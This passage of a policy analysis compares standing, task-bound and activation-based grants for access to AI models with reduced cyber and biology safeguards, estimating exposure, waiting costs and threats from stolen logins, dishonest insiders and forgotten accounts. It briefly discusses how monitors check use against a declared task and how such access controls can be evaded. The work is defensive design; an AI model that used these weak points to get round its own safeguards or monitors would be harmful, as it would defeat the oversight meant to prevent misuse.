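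| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Domain, tier of work, seats, workspace or role | None published | None published | Policy violation, too many seats, unmet security condition | Anthropic; the customer for each user |
| OpenAI's Daybreak, organisations | Domain, model, role or project, switch on each request | None, unless OpenAI retires the model | When the customer reports a change or OpenAI asks | Breach of terms, or OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI; the customer for each user |
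| OpenAI's Daybreak, individuals | Domain, model, one account | None | When OpenAI raised its security standard | Lapsed plan, weak account security, OpenAI's own fault | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Model, then a list of organisations | None | None before access returned | Government order | Commerce Department |
| AISI's cyber evaluations | Task, model | End of each run; none for eligibility | None published | Alert from security monitoring | AISI |
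| Pathogen laboratories | Named person, pathogens, rooms | Three years | FBI records check | Barred category, suspicion, no further need | US government; the laboratory |
| Computer administrators | Role, hours | Up to 24 hours per activation | Optional reviews | Time runs out | The employer |

A grant with a fixed end requires the holder to ask again for further access. Whether that inconvenience is justified depends on how much risk an open-ended grant carries and how long each request takes.

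### Exposure and friction

Exposure is the number of holders multiplied by the hours each holder's grant is active. Friction is the number of requests multiplied by the delay each one causes.

A hypothetical laboratory has 25 researchers who need reduced safeguards. Under standing grants their access is always open, so exposure is 25 × 8,760 = 219,000 person-hours a year. If each researcher instead does ten tasks a year and gets a 40-hour grant for each, exposure falls to 25 × 10 × 40 = 10,000 person-hours, less than a twentieth of the exposure under standing grants.

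Task-bound grants cause more delay than standing grants. If every request means waiting two working days, ten requests per researcher take up 500 person-days across the laboratory, against 50 for a single application each. The laboratory therefore loses 450 extra days, or 216,000 minutes at eight hours a day, to avoid 209,000 exposed hours. Task-bound grants are worthwhile if the expected loss from an exposed hour is greater than about one minute of a researcher's work.

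If an hour of a researcher's time costs $100, the extra waiting under short grants costs $360,000 a year. If a serious misuse would do $50 million of damage, short grants are worth that cost only if they cut the yearly chance of one by about 0.7 percentage points. A reduction that large seems doubtful for a team that analyses malware, with most offensive requests still blocked. For help with a pathogen that could kill thousands of people, the damage would be so much greater that a tiny reduction would justify the waiting.

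For k tasks a year of h hours each, with a wait of w working days per request, the break-even loss in minutes is 480(k − 1)w / (8,760 − kh). The number of researchers cancels out, but the result depends a good deal on k, h and w.

| Change to the example | Break-even loss per exposed hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 minute |
| Each grant also stays open overnight, from Monday morning to Friday evening | 1.1 minutes |
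| Researchers fill half the waiting time with other useful work | 0.5 minutes |
| Each request takes ten working days | 5.2 minutes |
| Fifty tasks of eight hours instead of ten of 40 | 5.6 minutes |
| One task a year | 0 |

A researcher with one long project loses nothing under a task-bound grant, since she has to apply once either way. Task-bound grants are a poor fit for frequent one-day jobs and for programs that review applications slowly. Anthropic's Red Team tier, for example, has a two-week review target, which Anthropic is currently missing.

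### Which threats a short grant stops

Short grants are most useful when administrators forget to close accounts. Suppose a researcher leaves the laboratory, the administrator forgets to remove her, and only a yearly review would catch the mistake. Her account would stay open for an average of six months, or about 4,400 hours, under a standing grant, but would close automatically within 40 hours under a task-bound grant. The same applies to someone who moves to another department.

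Task-bound grants reduce the risk from stolen credentials by less than they reduce the hours of access. A thief who struck at a random moment would find a given researcher's grant open less than 5% of the time, and would then have 20 hours on average before it closed. But a thief who uses malware on the researcher's laptop will often get in while she is working, and a patient one can wait for her next task unless the developer issues a new credential each time. In spring 2026, the flaw that gave a few of Anthropic's contractors an API key stayed open for several weeks. If the key had expired after 40 hours, they would have had to exploit the flaw repeatedly, giving Anthropic more chances to notice.

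A dishonest insider can invent a task. If a reviewer spots one false request in ten, an insider who needs a single grant succeeds nine times out of ten, while one who needs ten grants is caught about 65% of the time. Short grants therefore protect better against slow misuse than against a single theft of information. They protect even less when the insider's work is genuine. Bruce Ivins did real vaccine research at Fort Detrick, and a reviewer checking each of his projects would probably have kept approving them.

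A stated task also lets monitors check the holder's activity against it. The live monitors that Anthropic now asks evaluators to run use the declared scope this way, and the same idea would work for people. If a researcher approved to study a phishing campaign against a hospital starts asking about the controllers in a water plant, the mismatch is obvious. Under a standing grant for "security work", both requests look normal.

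The type of grant makes little difference to two threats in the table: agents that do their damage within hours, and exemptions that nobody granted, such as the one Anthropic's contractors had.

### Delay and careless approval

In the example, researchers do nothing while they wait. Real researchers write up results or work on something else, so a two-day wait may set them back by well under two days. It can also set them back by more, since a biologist whose cells are ready on Tuesday may have to start again if the approval arrives on Thursday.

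The calculation also omits the reviewer's time. Twenty-five researchers with ten tasks each would send 250 requests a year, about one every working day, and a manager could read those properly. A developer handling requests from many companies would struggle. If 100 companies each filled the 75 seats in Anthropic's middle tier and every user made ten requests a year, Anthropic would receive 75,000 requests a year, or 300 every working day.

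The customer would therefore have to approve individual tasks, while the developer vetted the organisation. A manager is better placed than a developer to know whether a task is real, but also wants it finished. After months of honest requests, many managers would approve the next one without reading it, as they tend to do with long access reviews. Careless approval removes the check on insiders, but short grants keep their other benefits. For example, a researcher who resigns loses access when the current grant expires, because they don't request a new one.

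Penetration testers already need written permission from the owner of the systems they test, and that permission normally names the systems and the dates. A task-bound grant could take its scope and end date from that document with almost no extra delay. Malware analysts have no similar document, because they work on whatever attackers send.

### The case for standing grants

Exploratory research is hard to specify in advance. Helton could hardly have been more precise about the git search that Claude Code blocked, because he did not yet know what he would find. A researcher who follows a flaw from one piece of software into the library it depends on has left the task she described, although she is doing what her employer wants. If the rules punish that, applicants will learn to describe their tasks as broadly as possible, and a task called "vulnerability research, all products" gives the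 same access as a standing grant but requires more paperwork.

Incident responders also need access immediately. If a hospital finds an intruder in its network on a Friday evening, a two-day review leaves its responders without the model until Sunday evening. A developer could issue emergency grants at once and review them afterwards, but an attacker could then get one by falsely claiming an emergency. Emergency grants are safer when the developer has already vetted the person asking, though vetting people in advance amounts to giving them standing eligibility.

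Standing grants can help monitors spot misuse, because steady use gives them a baseline. If an analyst has taken malware apart every weekday for a year, a night of requests for attack tools stands out. A new holder, or one whose access opens for a few days every other month, has no such record. This advantage is limited. An insider who misuses access from the start sets a misleading baseline, and an honest researcher who changes projects will look suspicious. The comparison also requires stored conversations, and Anthropic lets some customers opt out of having theirs stored. A developer could also keep a holder's records from one task-bound grant to the next and build a baseline from those.

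Renewals also go wrong, as some Daybreak users found in August. Suppose a renewal check wrongly rejects 2% of qualified researchers. With ten checks a year, about 18% of them, or four or five of the 25 in the example, would wrongly lose access at least once. A two-day waiting time does not account for these losses, which can be permanent where, as at OpenAI, Support cannot reverse a failed check. A developer with that policy should be cautious about requiring frequent renewals.

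### Standing eligibility with instant activation

Most objections to task-bound grants concern the wait before approval, while the objections to standing grants concern access that stays on when nobody is using it. A combined design addresses both. The developer vets a researcher once, and she remains eligible. The reduced safeguards stay off until she turns them on, which takes a minute, and they turn off automatically at the end of a session. The system logs who activated them, when, and the stated reason.

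In the same invented laboratory, this design would divide each researcher's 400 hours a year into 50 eight-hour sessions. The 25 researchers would activate their access 1,250 times a year, which would take about 21 working hours in total.

| | Standing grant | Task-bound grant | Standing eligibility with activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hours a year | 219,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Waiting a year | 50 person-days | 500 person-days | 50 person-days, plus 21 hours of activations |
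| Stolen login | Works at once | Works during a task | Works if the thief passes the activation check |
| Forgotten account | Open until someone removes it | Closes with the task | Open to activation until eligibility lapses |
| Dishonest insider | No added obstacle | Must invent a task for a reviewer | Must leave a false reason in the log |
| Emergency | Immediate | Waits for review | Immediate |

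The combined design is easily better on the numbers alone, but the figure of 10,000 open hours reflects real protection only if activation is hard for the wrong person, and the Daybreak toggle does not ensure that. If OpenAI asked individual users to touch the security key they already need each time they turned on the toggle, a thief who had hijacked a logged-in session would usually be unable to turn it on, and the researcher would lose a few seconds.

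A researcher who has resigned could still activate access until someone removed her eligibility, so eligibility should also expire, for example after 90 days without use or if a manager does not confirm it each year. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes such a rule.

The design protects against an insider less well than prior approval by an alert reviewer, but probably about as well as prior approval by a tired one. The log helps only if somebody reads it. The invented laboratory would produce five activations a working day, which one person could review in a few minutes. For the most dangerous work, a developer could also require a colleague's approval before the safeguards turn off, as employers can already do for administrator roles.

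The benefit is likely to shrink somewhat as frequent users start turning on their access every morning out of habit. If all 25 researchers kept it on throughout a 2,000-hour working year, exposure would rise to 50,000 hours, still less than a quarter of the figure for standing grants.

Activating access is harder for software that runs unattended, because a program cannot touch a security key. A person could activate access for one run and give the program a temporary token that lasts until the run ends. Anthropic's console has some of the parts for this, including single sign-on sessions for people and expiring tokens for programs, and Anthropic tells customers to check these when requests fail. But a session that ends after eight hours would interrupt an agent during a long evaluation, and some of Anthropic's evaluations ran for more than 30 hours. Such a run needs a limit tied to the job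 and a monitor that can stop it sooner.

Anthropic reported in August that since April it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to its systems that hold model weights or customer data. It similarly advises organisations approved for more than one tier to treat each grant "like any other privileged access" and to reserve Specialized Access for the small group whose work the Red Team tier still blocks. However, Anthropic's workspace grants stay active at all hours.

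A fully task-bound grant still makes sense for work that already has a start, an end and written authorisation, such as a test attack on a power grid or an outside evaluation of an unreleased model. It also makes sense where one answer could do irreversible harm, as with the most sensitive questions in virology. For everyday defensive work, the combined design seems better, because most defenders cannot predict what they will need next week and waiting for approval would do more damage than the added exposure.

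### Duration and renewal in policy proposals

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 give much more prominence to who gets access than to how long it lasts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues for "differential access", giving defenders better AI tools than attackers can get. Its *Asymmetry by Design* distinguishes three approaches. Under Promote Access, developers spread lower-risk abilities as widely as they can. Under Manage Access, they control the distribution of medium-risk abilities and prioritize certain defenders. The third approach, Deny by Default, starts from refusal, as its name suggests.

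A developer could easily set a grant length for each approach. Widely promoted tools need no expiry date, managed ones could use lasting eligibility with a yearly confirmation, and access to an ability that is off limits by default could end with the task that justified the exception. Grant length would then depend on the danger of what the grant unlocks, which is also the result of the break-even calculation.

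IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* is about what governments can do to bring AI to defenders while restricting abilities that threaten national security. After the June 2026 order, it would be useful for a government to publish under what conditions it would withdraw a model from vetted defenders and under what conditions it would restore their access.

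Cost and security limit what any grant can achieve. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so many defenders could not afford to use it widely even with permanent access. It also warns that managed access works only if developers can secure the models. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, where no expiry date applies.

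The people who coined "differential access" wrote in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into defensive capacity at the organisations that need it most. Anthropic restricted its strongest model to a small group at the time and has since admitted many more, but the criticism still applies to renewals. A bank can employ someone to manage its grants, but a small water utility with two IT staff may let one lapse.

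The main proposal in biology is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It covers specialised tools, some of which could make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens. The framework recommends tiers of access and gives guidance on the risk levels of tools, what makes a user legitimate and how to verify users. It also presents managed access as a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool. That oversight would provide the grounds for withdrawing access or readily renewing it.

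On its website, NTI asks that the criteria by which users first establish their legitimacy be "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied". Such criteria would be at least as useful at renewal, when a refusal could end a researcher's project. OpenAI falls short of this standard by refusing to explain failed verifications. It could tell a researcher that her employer's registration had lapsed without revealing how it detects forged passports.

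Yassif, of NTI, says the organisation will next define clear risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. Such a platform would be a good place to test expiry dates, because it would have real users but less commercial pressure than a developer's own product.

### Measuring the effect on researchers

The two-day wait in the example is a target from Anthropic's entry tier, not a measured wait. Anthropic publishes targets for most types of application, while OpenAI gives no review time on its main Daybreak page. Neither company reports on its program pages how long applicants wait, how much work they lose when access lapses, or how many give up.

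The published figures don't measure how a grant's length affects research. The refusal rate for student defenders shows how often refusals interrupted legitimate work, but not how much time the students lost. The vulnerability count from Anthropic's Glasswing partners has no comparison group whose access expired. Any calculation like the one above must therefore assume the size of that effect, and the break-even point could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

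A developer could measure the effect of renewal requirements at modest cost by approving new teams as usual, then randomly giving half of them standing access and the other half 30-day grants that they have to renew. After six months, it could compare the tasks each group finished, the days each lost to waiting and the number of teams that dropped out. It should also count the accounts that stayed open after their owners had left, because renewal is meant to reduce their number.

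Anthropic will soon have a rougher, unplanned test. When its Defense Access tier stops accepting API keys on 15 December 2026, some customers will have switched weeks earlier and others will be unprepared. If Anthropic compares the two groups' use of the program before and after the deadline, it will learn how many defenders a stricter credential rule interrupts, and for how long. Requiring permission for every task would probably interrupt more of them.
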